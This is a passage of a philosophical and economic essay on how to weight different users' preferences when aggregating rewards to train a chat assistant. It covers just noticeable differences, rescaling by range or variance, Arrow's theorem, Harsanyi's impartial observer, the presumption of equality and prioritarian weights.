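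Let society have a threshold δ₀ of its own, and suppose that i's utility rises by exactly one threshold. A smaller gain would be unnoticeable to i, and hence to society, while any larger gain would be noticeable to both. Society's utility must therefore rise by exactly δ₀. This is true whatever the other people have, so we can move from one allocation of goods to another by changing one person's goods at a time, adding δ₀ for every threshold gained and subtracting it for every threshold lost. The total is

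u₀(x) = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁(x₁) + … + (δ₀/δ_n)u_n(x_n).

Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their just noticeable difference. The formula is exact for allocations that differ by whole numbers of just noticeable differences. For other allocations, the theorem guarantees only that society's utility rises continuously with each person's utility.

Thresholds are treated equally because society is required to be no more sensitive than the person affected. Without this requirement, society could respond to differences that a person cannot notice and give that person several times more weight, or it could use a rule that isn't a sum. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that their axiom implicitly treats different people's thresholds as equal, so the theorem does not derive equality from choice data alone.

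Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who had derived a similar result in 1975, accepts the theorem but disputes the name "weighted utilitarianism", which Argenziano and Gilboa give their rule. He argues that it is the same as his own rule, which he calls unweighted. If one unit of utility is a just noticeable difference for everyone, all the weights are 1. If each person's utility keeps its own scale, someone whose just noticeable difference is 0.5 units needs a weight of 2. Ng calls the choice between these conventions "a pure normalization". By the same reasoning, it is impossible to tell from a rule's weights alone whether it treats people equally.

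Ng also identifies a limit of the consistency axiom, which is plausible if people care only about their own goods and nothing public changes. But a chat assistant's single policy for all users is a public good (or bad), because a developer can't change type A's answers without changing type B's. Ng addresses this by holding other people's *utility* constant instead of their goods. The theorem still follows, but he concedes that consumer choices alone no longer provide enough information.

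Counting just noticeable differences gives sensible results in some cases. A driver with a disability may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the office, while a colleague may not, so the rule gives the nearer space to the driver with the disability. It also favours progressive taxes if, as seems likely, $100 makes more noticeable differences to a poor person's life than to a rich one's.

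The objection is that people should not get more influence because they notice finer differences. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a wine connoisseur and a novice who can hardly tell a good bottle from a bad one. The rule gives the connoisseur the good bottle, even if the connoisseur acquired this taste only by being rich. They reply that taste can develop. In a two-period model, giving the novice some good wine now can be worthwhile because the novice will then notice more later.

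This is a reason to educate people, but it doesn't help anyone who cannot learn or has no time to. It also doesn't show that a person who detects twice as many gradations between two wines enjoys the better one twice as much. Similarly, a professional editor may reliably spot differences between two drafts that a hurried reader misses, even though the reader has more at stake in the text.

Edgeworth's earlier work shows how badly such weights can go wrong. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) reports that in his 1877 book, Edgeworth multiplied each being's pleasure by a "capacity for pleasure" that depended on its place in a supposed order of evolution. He denied that a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, should count for one, and held that a cultivated man had an advantage over a pauper. Baccini argues that Edgeworth applied the same logic to race,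 sex and class. Even someone who agrees that a greater pleasure should count for more could reject these weights, because Edgeworth relied on the hierarchy instead of evidence about what people felt.

### Range, variance and money

Other proposals rescale each person's rewards. Relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatised in 1999, sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for dividing each person's rewards by their standard deviation, so that everyone's rewards have the same variance. Both methods remove the hidden weight k_u, because when someone chooses twice as consistently, the gaps between their rewards double, but so do the range and standard deviation. Another possibility is to measure gains by what people would pay for them.

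The table also includes the third option from Shirali and colleagues' example, which both types give a reward of 4. The last row shows the hypothetical case where A would pay $2 for each point of reward and B would pay $1.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average of the rewards as given | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average with equal ranges | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
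| Average with equal variances | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Average in dollars | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

Each row is an average with equal weights, but option 2 wins on the rewards as given, ties with option 1 when the ranges are equal, and loses to it on the other two measures. With equal variances, B's gap of 6 points becomes 2.29 standard deviations, and A's gap of 5 points becomes 2.43.

Equalising ranges or variances can also discard information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If there are only two options and no one is indifferent, each person's gap becomes the same size, and the average reduces to a majority vote. In the earlier example, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The inoffensive answer has the higher expected reward before rescaling, but with equal ranges the offensive one wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

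With more options, the result depends on which ones the developer includes. Suppose someone adds a fourth answer to the table, which A rates −4 and B rates 3. A's range doubles to 10, so A's gap between options 1 and 2 counts for half as much as before, and option 2 now wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Option 2 also overtakes option 1 if we equalise variances instead. This happens even though neither type likes the new answer best and their ratings of the other answers haven't changed. Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by measuring the range over a fixed set of feasible options, but nobody could rate everything that a chat assistant might write.

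Measuring reward in dollars does not depend on the list of options, but it makes the average depend on wealth. If A pays more per point only because A is richer, the dollar average gives A more weight for being richer. If B instead paid $2 per point and A paid $1, option 2 would win by 9.5 to 6. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe the weights implicit in a competitive market as "one dollar one vote" and Edgeworth's as "one person one vote".

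Whitfill and Slocum combine two of these methods. They collect payments and then divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying a reward by a constant makes no difference. This is true for one person's rewards, but dividing five people's rewards by five different constants changes how much each person counts. Their method makes sense if, as they interpret it, all the annotators help to estimate the developer's preference. It would need a separate argument if the annotators represented different user types.

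According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026), a common unit requires some way of changing the situation, such as handing out t dollars, that raises everyone's utility by t wherever they start. Money passes this test only if a dollar is worth the same to a person at every level of wealth. When several units pass, they can lead to different rankings.

Weighting people equally can favor different options depending on whether their preferences are measured in money or time. Suppose A would pay $2 to save a minute and B would pay 50 cents. A would pay $4 to get option 1 instead of option 2, and B would pay $3 to get option 2 instead of option 1. Measured in dollars, option 1 wins. But A's $4 is worth 2 minutes to A, and B's $3 is worth 6 minutes to B, so measured in minutes, option 2 wins.

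Caradonna and Raines also show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. The Nash product can be treated as a sum because its logarithm is a sum of logarithms. They do not claim that their utilities reflect what people feel, and they say that choosing between admissible units requires further economic or normative considerations.

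### What happens without a common unit

If no unit is acceptable, weighted sums fail the same kind of test that excluded max-min. The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem concerns methods that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No such method satisfies the Pareto condition, avoids giving one person the power of a dictator, and makes the ranking of any two options depend only on how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Sen showed in 1970 that using utilities, which contain more information than rankings, doesn't avoid this result if each person's utility has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

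By independence, the overall ranking of options 1 and 2 can use only people's utilities for those two options. Suppose A gains 5 from option 1 and B loses 6. If every person has their own unit, we can rewrite these numbers as a gain of 1 and a loss of 1, or as a gain of 100 and a loss of 0.01, without changing anything that is supposed to matter. The only information left is that A prefers option 1 and B prefers option 2. Utilities then provide no more information than rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

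Shirali and colleagues require that all rewards consistent with the data lead to the same best policy. If the noise in people's choices may differ between types by unknown amounts, the data don't determine the unit or the zero point of any type's reward scale. The expected reward then fails the requirement, and so does every other weighted sum except one that gives all the weight to a single type. Their argument for a weighted sum therefore depends on assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

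Equalising ranges or variances avoids Sen's result by giving up independence, which is why the fourth answer could change the ranking of options 1 and 2. The Nash product of gains over a refusal avoids it the same way. The product needs no common unit, because doubling B's gains doubles it for every option, but the ranking of two answers depends on a third, the refusal. With a common unit we can keep independence. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on such a unit and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities.

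### Whether comparison is a value judgement

The economist Lionel Robbins held in the 1930s that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's requires a value judgement, which observation cannot supply. Caradonna and Raines report a broad consensus among economists that any systematic method of comparison must draw on such judgements. Argenziano and Gilboa partly disagree, because they think ordinary choices contain enough information to make comparisons of utility differences meaningful. Their argument establishes that the number of just noticeable differences between two options is, in principle, a matter of fact. Whether one just noticeable difference for person A matters as much as one for person B is a separate question, and they say a society could give B more weight without contradicting the data.

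A sceptic of this sort can accept that some comparisons aren't arbitrary. Most people are confident that walking from a distant parking space is a greater burden for a driver with a disability than for a healthy colleague, and few would abandon that judgement because it is partly moral. The sceptic argues that a developer who claims to weight people equally has already made such a judgement by choosing a unit.

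That makes it harder to say who has to justify their weights. Suppose a developer halves type B's rewards because B's members choose twice as consistently as everyone else. Shirali and colleagues could object that B now has half the weight of other people and ask for a strong justification. The developer could answer that B's rewards were in a unit half the size of everyone else's, so the original average gave B double weight. Both would be describing the same formula, and preference data could not show which of them was right.

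## The arguments for making the weights equal

A developer who has chosen a unit still needs a reason to multiply everyone's rewards by the same number. Shirali and colleagues call the expected reward natural but don't argue for it. Philosophers and economists have offered arguments that could supply a reason, based on impartiality, ignorance about who deserves more, and the idea that only unequal treatment needs justification.

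### Anonymity

Anonymity requires that the ranking of options stays the same when people swap rewards. If the ranking comes from a weighted sum, this makes all the weights equal. Take any two people, i and j. Option x gives i one point and everyone else nothing, and option y gives j one point and everyone else nothing. Their scores are

F(x) = c + w_i and F(y) = c + w_j.

Swapping the rewards of i and j turns x into y and y into x. If either option ranked above the other, the swap would reverse their ranking. So the two options must tie, and w_i = w_j. This holds for every pair, so all n people have the same weight, which is positive by the Pareto condition. We can set it to 1/n, since rescaling the score has the same effect as changing the penalty β. A type with population share p contains pn people, so its total weight is p, and the weighted sum is the expected reward.

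The result depends on swapping rewards between individual people. If whole types swapped rewards instead, the same proof would give each type equal weight regardless of its size. Anonymity therefore already assumes that equal standing belongs to people rather than groups.

The moral idea behind the condition is old. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill attributes to Jeremy Bentham the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case. This exception depends on the amount of good, so a larger gain still counts for more than a smaller one.

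Counting people equally in this sense can leave them with very unequal shares. A planner who divides money to maximise total welfare keeps moving dollars until one more would add the same amount of welfare wherever it went. In the 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen reports an interpretation on which treating everyone's interests equally means equalising these marginal gains. In an example from Stewart (2021), *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, two people share $100. One person's welfare equals the number of dollars they receive, and the other's equals the square root of the number they receive. Total welfare is highest when the first gets $99.75 and the second gets 25 cents.

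One objection to arguing from anonymity is that the argument assumes its conclusion. For a weighted sum, anonymity and equal weights are equivalent, so anyone who doubts one has the same reason to doubt the other. Herbert Spencer similarly objected that utilitarianism presupposes that everyone has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that it supposes only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them, and that this is the principle of utility itself, not a premise behind it. His reply seems right, but it concedes that the principle needs support from elsewhere. Still, anonymity makes it clearer that its opponents must think it better for A to get a point than for B to get it, even though the two outcomes are otherwise the same.

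Anonymity rules out more than favouritism towards particular individuals, which few people would defend. Suppose a rule gives triple weight to anyone with diabetes, and A has diabetes but B does not. Swapping their rewards can change the ranking, so the rule violates anonymity. Yet the rule does not favour A as an individual, because if A and B swapped everything, including the illness, B would get the triple weight instead.

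Anonymity combines the claim that nobody matters more just for being who they are with the claim that nothing about people matters except their rewards. Few people dispute the first claim, but those who propose extra weight for need or competence dispute the second, because a list of rewards leaves out both. Anonymity can't settle that dispute because it already includes the second claim.

In Harsanyi's framework for lotteries, a condition weaker than anonymity can also lead to equal weights. Karni and Weymark (2024) add to his axioms an impartiality requirement that applies only when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The result is relative utilitarianism, which puts everyone's utility on a 0-to-1 scale. But applying the requirement depends on a definition of "equal strength", so it settles the unit and the weights together.

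### The impartial observer

Harsanyi thought that he could derive equal weights from rational choice. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, imagined someone choosing a distribution of income without knowing which position in it would be theirs. The economist William Vickrey had published the same idea in a single paragraph in 1945. Harsanyi's paper was only two pages long, and Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the premises that the mature version of the argument needs:

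- An impartial judgement is one that a person would make without knowing who they were.
- Someone who doesn't know who they are should assume an equal chance of being each person.
- The observer ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility.
- The observer judges each person's position by that person's own tastes.
- All observers agree about how one person's position compares with another's.

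With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them. The expected utility of option x is therefore

V(x) = (1/n)u₁(x) + … + (1/n)u_n(x),

which is the average. In the earlier example, where 90% of users gain 1 point from a new answer and 10% lose 5, the observer expects to gain 0.4 and accepts it.

Harsanyi and Vickrey differ in their premise about tastes. Vickrey compared the observer to an immigrant who chooses a country without knowing what income to expect there, but who keeps their own preferences. A developer who asks which answers *she* would want in a random user's place reasons the same way, and if she likes short answers, she will conclude that everyone should get them. From 1955 onwards, Harsanyi required the observer to take on the other person's attitudes as well as their circumstances. This is a better model of impartiality, but it requires interpersonal comparisons.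 Mongin argues that Harsanyi never adequately defended the assumption that all observers would make the same comparisons. Without that assumption, each observer arrives at a different sum.

The weights in Harsanyi's formula are the observer's chances of being each person, so they are equal only because he assumes equal chances. An observer with a 75% chance of being A and a 25% chance of being B would maximise 0.75u_A + 0.25u_B, which counts A three times as much as B. Harsanyi nevertheless claims, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, to reach the mean "without any additional ethical postulates".

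The philosopher John Rawls rejected that premise in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Harsanyi had inferred equal chances from ignorance by using the principle of insufficient reason, which says that possibilities are equally likely if we have no reason to think otherwise. As Mongin recounts, Rawls endorsed the standard objections to this principle and concluded that people behind a veil of ignorance should not use probabilities at all. He wanted them to choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad.

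One standard objection is that the principle gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. An observer who treats each person as equally likely assigns a 10% chance to being in the minority and accepts the new answer, while one who treats the two user types as equally likely assigns a 50% chance and rejects it. Ignorance alone is not a reason to choose one list over the other.

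Rawls's alternative, maximin, also has problems, because it judges each option only by its worst case. Stewart adapts a well-known example in which one option yields 10⁶⁰ in 99 states of the world and 10⁻⁷ in the remaining one, while the other yields 10⁻⁶ in all hundred. Maximin requires choosing the second option, which gives up almost 10⁶⁰ in each of 99 states to gain less than a millionth in the other. This counts against maximin, but it doesn't show that the chances are equal.

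A better defence of Harsanyi drops the appeal to ignorance. It gives the observer an equal chance of being each person because we want to consider each person equally, and it lists people rather than types for the same reason. Mongin objects that Harsanyi's argument uses impartiality in the sense of not knowing who one is, while equal treatment of individuals is another sense of the word. He thinks equal treatment is a good moral idea, but that assuming it from the start "takes the edge off the argument". He concludes that the theorem cannot take us all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism. The observer then helps us picture equal weights but gives us no independent reason to adopt them.

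### Fairness and the separateness of persons

Other critics accept the equal chances but object to how the observer uses them. The coin-toss objection in Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) applies here too. The observer is indifferent between tossing a coin for a good and giving it outright to one person, although only the toss gives the other person a "fair shake".

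The same problem can arise for an assistant. Suppose half the users give long summaries 4 points and short ones 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If the assistant always writes long summaries, the average reward is 2. If it writes long and short ones equally often, the average is still 2, but each group gets the length it prefers half the time.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues report Harsanyi's 1975 reply. He doubted that random choice had any value for fairness, and argued that if it did, the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being each person. He thus treats a chance of having been somebody else as equivalent to a chance of getting the good oneself. Grant and colleagues show that an observer who is always indifferent between these two kinds of lottery must ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. A chance of having been born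 with different tastes does little for someone who receives the wrong kind of summary every time.

Diamond's objection shows that equal weights may not be enough for fairness. It doesn't support unequal weights, since both groups count equally under either policy. In practice, training with a penalty for straying from the reference policy makes the assistant randomize between answers that tie, though for reasons unrelated to fairness.

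Rawls raised a more general complaint, that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A patient who endures an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache gets the benefit as well as the pain, but when one person is harmed for another's benefit, the person harmed gets nothing in return. The observer's reasoning hides this difference by replacing a conflict between people with a gamble for one person. The new answer looks like a good bet to someone who will probably be in the majority, but the actual members of the minority never had a chance of being in the majority and lose 5 points.

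Defenders of the average can reply that any single policy disadvantages someone. Keeping the old answer deprives nine users of a point each for every user it spares a loss. Averaging also counts the minority's loss in full. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the complaint is about adding up gains and losses across people, and unequal weights add them up too. Doubling the minority's weight would change the score from 0.4 to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and rule out the new answer, but a somewhat larger gain for the majority would make the score positive again. Anyone persuaded by Rawls here has a reason to limit what sums may decide, for example with rights, but not to prefer different fixed weights.

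### Ignorance about who deserves more

A developer can defend equal weights without believing that people deserve them. Suppose the developer is sure that one of two people, A and B, deserves a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, but thinks each is equally likely to deserve the 3. A's expected weight is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and so is B's. Because the score is linear in the weights, the expected score is 2r_A + 2r_B, which ranks options just as an unweighted sum does. The same holds whenever swapping A and B would leave the developer's probabilities unchanged.

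The economist Abba Lerner made a similar argument about income in 1944. He imagined a planner who has a fixed sum to distribute and doesn't know who would benefit most from it. Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, generalised the result, which Stewart states with four assumptions:

- The total income is fixed.
- Each person's welfare is a concave function of income, meaning that an extra dollar never adds more than the one before.
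- Social welfare rises with individual welfare, is concave, and stays the same when people swap welfare levels.
- Every way of matching people with welfare functions is equally likely.

An equal distribution therefore maximises expected social welfare. With two people, a split of $80 and $20 has the same expected welfare as the reverse split, because the planner doesn't know who is who. Giving each person $50 is halfway between the two splits, and by concavity the halfway point is at least as good as their average. The equal split is therefore at least as good as either unequal one.

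Lerner assumed that social welfare is the sum of individual welfare, an assumption Sen's version doesn't need. But both treat people's welfare symmetrically from the start and conclude that their *incomes* should be equal. Their theorems can therefore serve as a model for the argument about unknown weights, but can't replace it.

Thistle (2007) notes in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* that the assumption of equal likelihood has drawn the most criticism. The economist Ian Little wrote that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and Jan Graaff said much the same. Sen and others defended Lerner's conclusion without the assumption by proving that an equal distribution also maximises the lowest social welfare that could result. In Stewart's example, giving two people $50 each produces a total welfare of 57.07, regardless of which person has which welfare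 function. A split of $99.75 and 25 cents produces 100.25 if the planner guesses correctly who has which function and 10.24 otherwise.

This answer works for equal incomes but not for equal weights, which do need the equal probabilities. A cautious developer who scores each option by its worst case would use the lower of 3r_A + r_B and r_A + 3r_B. That equals r_A + r_B plus twice the lower of the two rewards, so it gives extra weight to whichever type has the lower reward. Rewards of 1.5 each would score 6 and beat rewards of 4 and 0, which would score 4 despite their higher sum. The score would also depend on the constants added to the rewards, which preference data do not determine.

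Stewart takes a middle position, representing complete ignorance by the set of all probability assignments instead of a single uniform one. Most of the decision rules he considers then permit the equal split of income, but several also permit the split of $99.75 and 25 cents, because it is the best choice under one of the assignments in the set. He concludes that Little and Graaff were wrong to think nothing follows from ignorance, but what does follow depends on the decision rule.

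The argument fails when the evidence is asymmetric, even if we accept equal probabilities as the right response to ignorance. If the developer becomes 60% confident that A is the one who deserves a weight of 3, the expected weights are 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B. An option in which A gains 1 point and B loses 1.1 lowers the weighted total under equal weights, but under these weights it raises the total by 2.2 − 1.98 = 0.22. The effect is much larger in Stewart's example, where a planner who is 60% confident about who has which welfare function maximises expected welfare by giving one person about $98 and the other about $2.

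Developers usually have some evidence that bears on the weights. They may know that some annotators hurry, or that a question matters more to some users than to others. The argument from ignorance therefore applies only when they know nothing relevant or when their evidence happens to balance. Nor does it imply that unequal weights need *strong* justification, since slight evidence is enough to make the weights slightly unequal.

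### The presumption of equality

Shirali and colleagues' claim that unequal weights require strong justification is closer to what philosophers call the presumption of equality. Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of it in the 1950s: "equality needs no reasons, only inequality does so". In his example, dividing a cake equally among ten people needs no explanation, but giving someone a larger share does. Stanley Benn and Richard Peters agreed in 1959 that the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to make distinctions. In *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, Gosepath (2014) finds the same idea in Sidgwick, who spoke of an *onus probandi*, or burden of proof.

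It is less obvious why the burden of justification should fall on unequal treatment. Räikkä (2019), in *Distribution and ignorance*, quotes critics such as D. E. Browne and Richard Norman, who argue that having no reason to treat people differently doesn't give us a reason to treat them alike. Norman says that if there are no reasons at all, an equal division is as arbitrary as any other. A contributor to The Spectator's *Liberalism and Equality* went further in 1956, arguing against Berlin that where people's circumstances differ greatly, equal treatment often seems unfair and needs justifying.

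Räikkä replies that a presumption is a practical tool and doesn't need evidence that people are alike. He imagines an employer who owes two builders two paintings, to be divided by how efficiently each worked, which she can't find out. If she gives both paintings to one builder, both may go to the wrong person, but if she gives them one each, at most one will. *Presumption of equality* (Rabinowicz, 2008) makes the related suggestion that equal treatment minimises the expected unfairness of the outcome when there is no information to tell people apart.

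This defence works because equality lies in the middle of the possibilities. Räikkä shows that it fails if the employer is only choosing between giving each builder one painting and giving both to the first builder, because either mistake would then misplace one painting. The same problem can arise with weights. If the serious proposals are to give disadvantaged people a weight of 1 or a weight of 2, equal weights are at one end of the range, and a developer who wanted to limit the largest possible error would choose something like 1.5.

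Gosepath offers a moral defence instead. He starts from the premise that people are moral equals and owe each other reasons for how they distribute things. Anyone who receives less than others can ask why, and if nobody can give a reason they could accept, the unequal distribution is illegitimate and only an equal one remains. He rejects three rival defaults (treating every distribution as acceptable, drawing lots, and leaving things as they are) because they too would leave some people with less, without a reason that relates to their claims.

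Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, doubts that equal moral worth favours equal shares, because it is also compatible with giving people what they deserve, or even with a winner-takes-all lottery with equal odds for everyone. She adds that some egalitarians use equal worth to justify both an equal starting point and some departures from it, such as those resulting from people's choices. If both treat people as equals, it is unclear why equal shares should be the default.

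Her criticism is about shares of goods and seems less damaging to equal weights. A weight determines how much someone's interests count in a decision, which is closer to moral standing than a share of goods is. Gosepath himself distinguishes treating people as equals from treating them identically, since adults and children, for example, need different numbers of calories. Equal weights allow for that distinction, because maximizing an equally weighted average gives more resources to whoever gains more from them. Still, someone can support extra weight for urgent needs without denying that people have equal moral standing.

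Another objection comes from the legal scholar Westen, who argued in 1982 that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until some other value determines which cases are alike. Once we have that value, he argued, we can apply it directly without mentioning equality. For example, a developer can weight each user equally or each conversation equally. Both rules treat like cases alike by their own standard, so we can't choose between them just by deciding to treat people equally.

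*In Defense of Equality*, a reply to Westen, argues that he has shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, and that we need the concept to explain why different treatment matters at all. This is a persuasive defence of the concept. It also suggests that a presumption of equal weights has definite content, and excludes many alternatives, once we have specified which people count and the unit in which their reward is measured. But we can't derive either from the presumption, so a developer who disagrees about one of them could cite it in support of different weights.

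If we accept the presumption, we need to know how good a reason must be to defeat it. Gosepath compares it to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, which suggests a very high standard. Räikkä thinks this is too demanding. In his second version of the example, witnesses tell the employer that builder A did all the work, and the evidence makes it 85% likely that A deserves both paintings, 10% likely that each builder deserves one, and 5% likely that B deserves both. If she gives both to A, the expected number of misplaced paintings is 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2. If she gives them one each, it is 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9. It would be strange to insist on an equal division here, even though she can't prove that A deserves more.

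Someone could still insist on it by holding that wrongly treating equals unequally is much worse than wrongly treating unequals equally. With these numbers, the first error would have to be more than 4.5 times as bad as the second for each misplaced painting. Räikkä cites the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that people in modern Western societies usually resent getting less than someone they consider their equal more than they resent getting the same as someone they consider less deserving. That is a reason for some caution about unequal weights, though it concerns how people react and not what they are owed. Developers who set the weights themselves could also be tempted to favour their most profitable users, which may be a further reason for caution. Neither reason supports a fixed standard of proof for every case.

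The presumption of equality applies when nobody has offered a reason for treating people differently, so a developer who knows nothing relevant about the users should weight them equally. A sufficient reason overrides the presumption, which then can't be counted as a further argument for equal weights. If someone proposes giving people with diabetes more weight in questions about insulin, the developer may answer that the reason is too weak or that the facts are wrong, but repeating that equality is the default would not answer the proposal.

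## Extra weight for people who are worse off

Shirali and colleagues themselves suggest that a policymaker may want unequal weights in order to do more for disadvantaged people. Some supporters of this idea think that help does more good for people who have little, but an accurate reward already reflects that. Others think that even a benefit of the same size matters more for such people, which leads to a rule that isn't affine. Giving everyone in a disadvantaged group a higher weight does fit the affine formula, but it can miss the people who most need help.

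### Larger benefits and more important ones

Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their yearly income in dollars. An extra $100 adds about 0.50 to the welfare of someone who earns $10,000, but only 0.25 for someone who earns $40,000. A planner who maximises the unweighted sum of welfare therefore gives the money to the poorer person. Blackorby and colleagues note that utilitarians don't care how people share a fixed total of utility, but can still care about income inequality and special needs. The philosopher Derek Parfit observes in *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture, that even utilitarians usually favour helping the badly off, because the badly off tend to be easier to help.

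If an assistant's plain explanation of a benefits form is worth 5 points to people who depend on the payment and 1 point to everyone else, the average reward already includes that difference.

Parfit was interested in cases where the worse-off person is harder to help. He took an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagined choosing a home for two children, one healthy and one with a painful condition. The ill child could get treatment in the city, but the healthy child would gain more from a suburb than the ill child would from the city. The first columns below show Parfit's figures for the children's welfare, and the others show sums of various functions of those figures.

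| | Healthy child | Ill child | Sum of w | Sum of √w | Sum of ln w | Sum of −1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | 5.30 | −0.150 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | 5.42 | −0.151 |

The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the ill child. Parfit explained this judgement by the Priority View, his name for prioritarianism. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, define it as ranking outcomes by

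g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_n),

where w is a person's welfare and g is a strictly increasing, strictly concave function. Every extra point of welfare adds to the score, but by less than the point before it.

Each function in the table except w is of this kind, but only −1/w favours the city, and only narrowly. To favour the city, one point for the ill child has to matter more than five for the healthy one, which takes a very strong priority. With −1/w, a small benefit to someone at 1 matters 10,000 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. Parfit doesn't say how strong the priority should be and thinks we must use our judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example against making it absolute. Many people have a serious illness, and one of them also has headaches. A pill could either keep that person's headaches from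 getting slightly worse or cure a large group of the others of the illness. If the person with headaches is even slightly worse off than the others, leximin favours using the pill for the headaches.

Prioritarians and utilitarians disagree most directly about transfers that leave total welfare unchanged. Suppose one person's welfare falls from 10 to 7 and another's rises from 2 to 5. A utilitarian is indifferent, while a prioritarian considers this an improvement, as the Pigou-Dalton condition requires. Matthew Adler defends the condition by comparing people's claims. The gain and the loss are the same size, so if a person's level of welfare affects the strength of their claim at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. A utilitarian would deny that it does, so the argument clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

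### Why priority is not a fixed weight

Under prioritarianism, a small gain counts in proportion to the slope of g at the person's current welfare. If g is the square root, the slope is 1/(2√w), which is 0.25 at a welfare of 4 and 0.1 at 25. A small gain to someone at 4 therefore counts 2.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at 25, and a person's weight changes as their welfare changes. An affine rule keeps each person's weight fixed at every welfare level, so prioritarianism isn't affine and fails Shirali and colleagues' test.

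Prioritarianism still satisfies anonymity because it applies the same function to everyone. If two people swap places, they also swap priority. A prioritarian can therefore claim to weigh people equally while giving more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

The view requires knowing how well off people are, as well as how much they gain. Parfit assumes that going from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as going from 99 to 100, and that we can tell who is at 9 and who is at 99. Pairwise choices can at best show how much each type gains, but not how well off it is, because each type's scale has its own zero.

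Giving the reward scales a common zero would not be enough either. Standard prioritarianism applies to a person's welfare over a whole lifetime, whereas a reward measures how good one answer is. A developer who took the square root of rewards would give priority to whoever likes an answer least, and that could be a very well-off person who is hard to please when asking for jokes.

A developer could get information about levels from other sources, such as surveys of income or health. Let W_i be person i's lifetime welfare without the new answer, and suppose that the reward r_i(y) measures what answer y adds to it. If the addition is small, then

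g(W_i + r_i(y)) ≈ g(W_i) + g′(W_i) r_i(y),

where g′ is the slope of g. Summed over people, the right-hand side is a constant plus a weighted sum of rewards. With the square root, for instance, an answer worth 0.1 to someone at 4 raises their term from 2 to 2.02485, and the approximation gives 2.025.

So when an answer affects people's lives only slightly, prioritarianism leads to nearly the same choices as an affine rule with higher weights for the worse off. The affine rule passes the test that prioritarianism fails, because its weights come from outside the preference data and don't change when a constant is added to the rewards. The approximation is poor for answers that could change someone's life, such as advice about a serious illness.

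### Group weights as a proxy

Developers rarely know how well off each person is, but they may know that people in one group tend to be worse off than others. They can then give that whole group a higher fixed weight. This keeps the rule affine but uses group membership as a proxy for being badly off.

Suppose person A is well off but lives in a poor region, with a welfare of 64, and person B is badly off but lives in a rich one, with a welfare of 9. A new answer would raise A's welfare by 1 point and lower B's by 1.5. With equal weights, this counts as a loss, since total welfare falls by 0.5. If people in the poor region count double, it counts as an improvement, since the weighted total rises by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, even though B has much less than A and would lose more than A gains. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare would reject the new answer, because A's square root rises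 by 0.06 and B's falls by 0.26.

Even an imperfect proxy for welfare can improve the weights. Suppose 80% of people in the poor region are at 4 and 20% are at 25, while in the rich region the shares are reversed. With the square root, the average slope is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 in the poor region and 0.13 in the rich one. A prioritarian who knows only where people live should therefore give each person in the poor region about 1.7 times the weight of each person in the rich one. This is less than the 2.5 times they would give someone they knew to be at 4 rather than 25. The more weakly a group label is related to welfare, the closer its weight should be to 1.

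For small stakes, these average weights give the same result as individual weights if everyone in a region has the same rewards. They can give the wrong result when the better-off members of the poor region want different things from their neighbours. This is a reason to attach the weights to user types, whose members share a reward function, instead of to broad categories such as region or sex.

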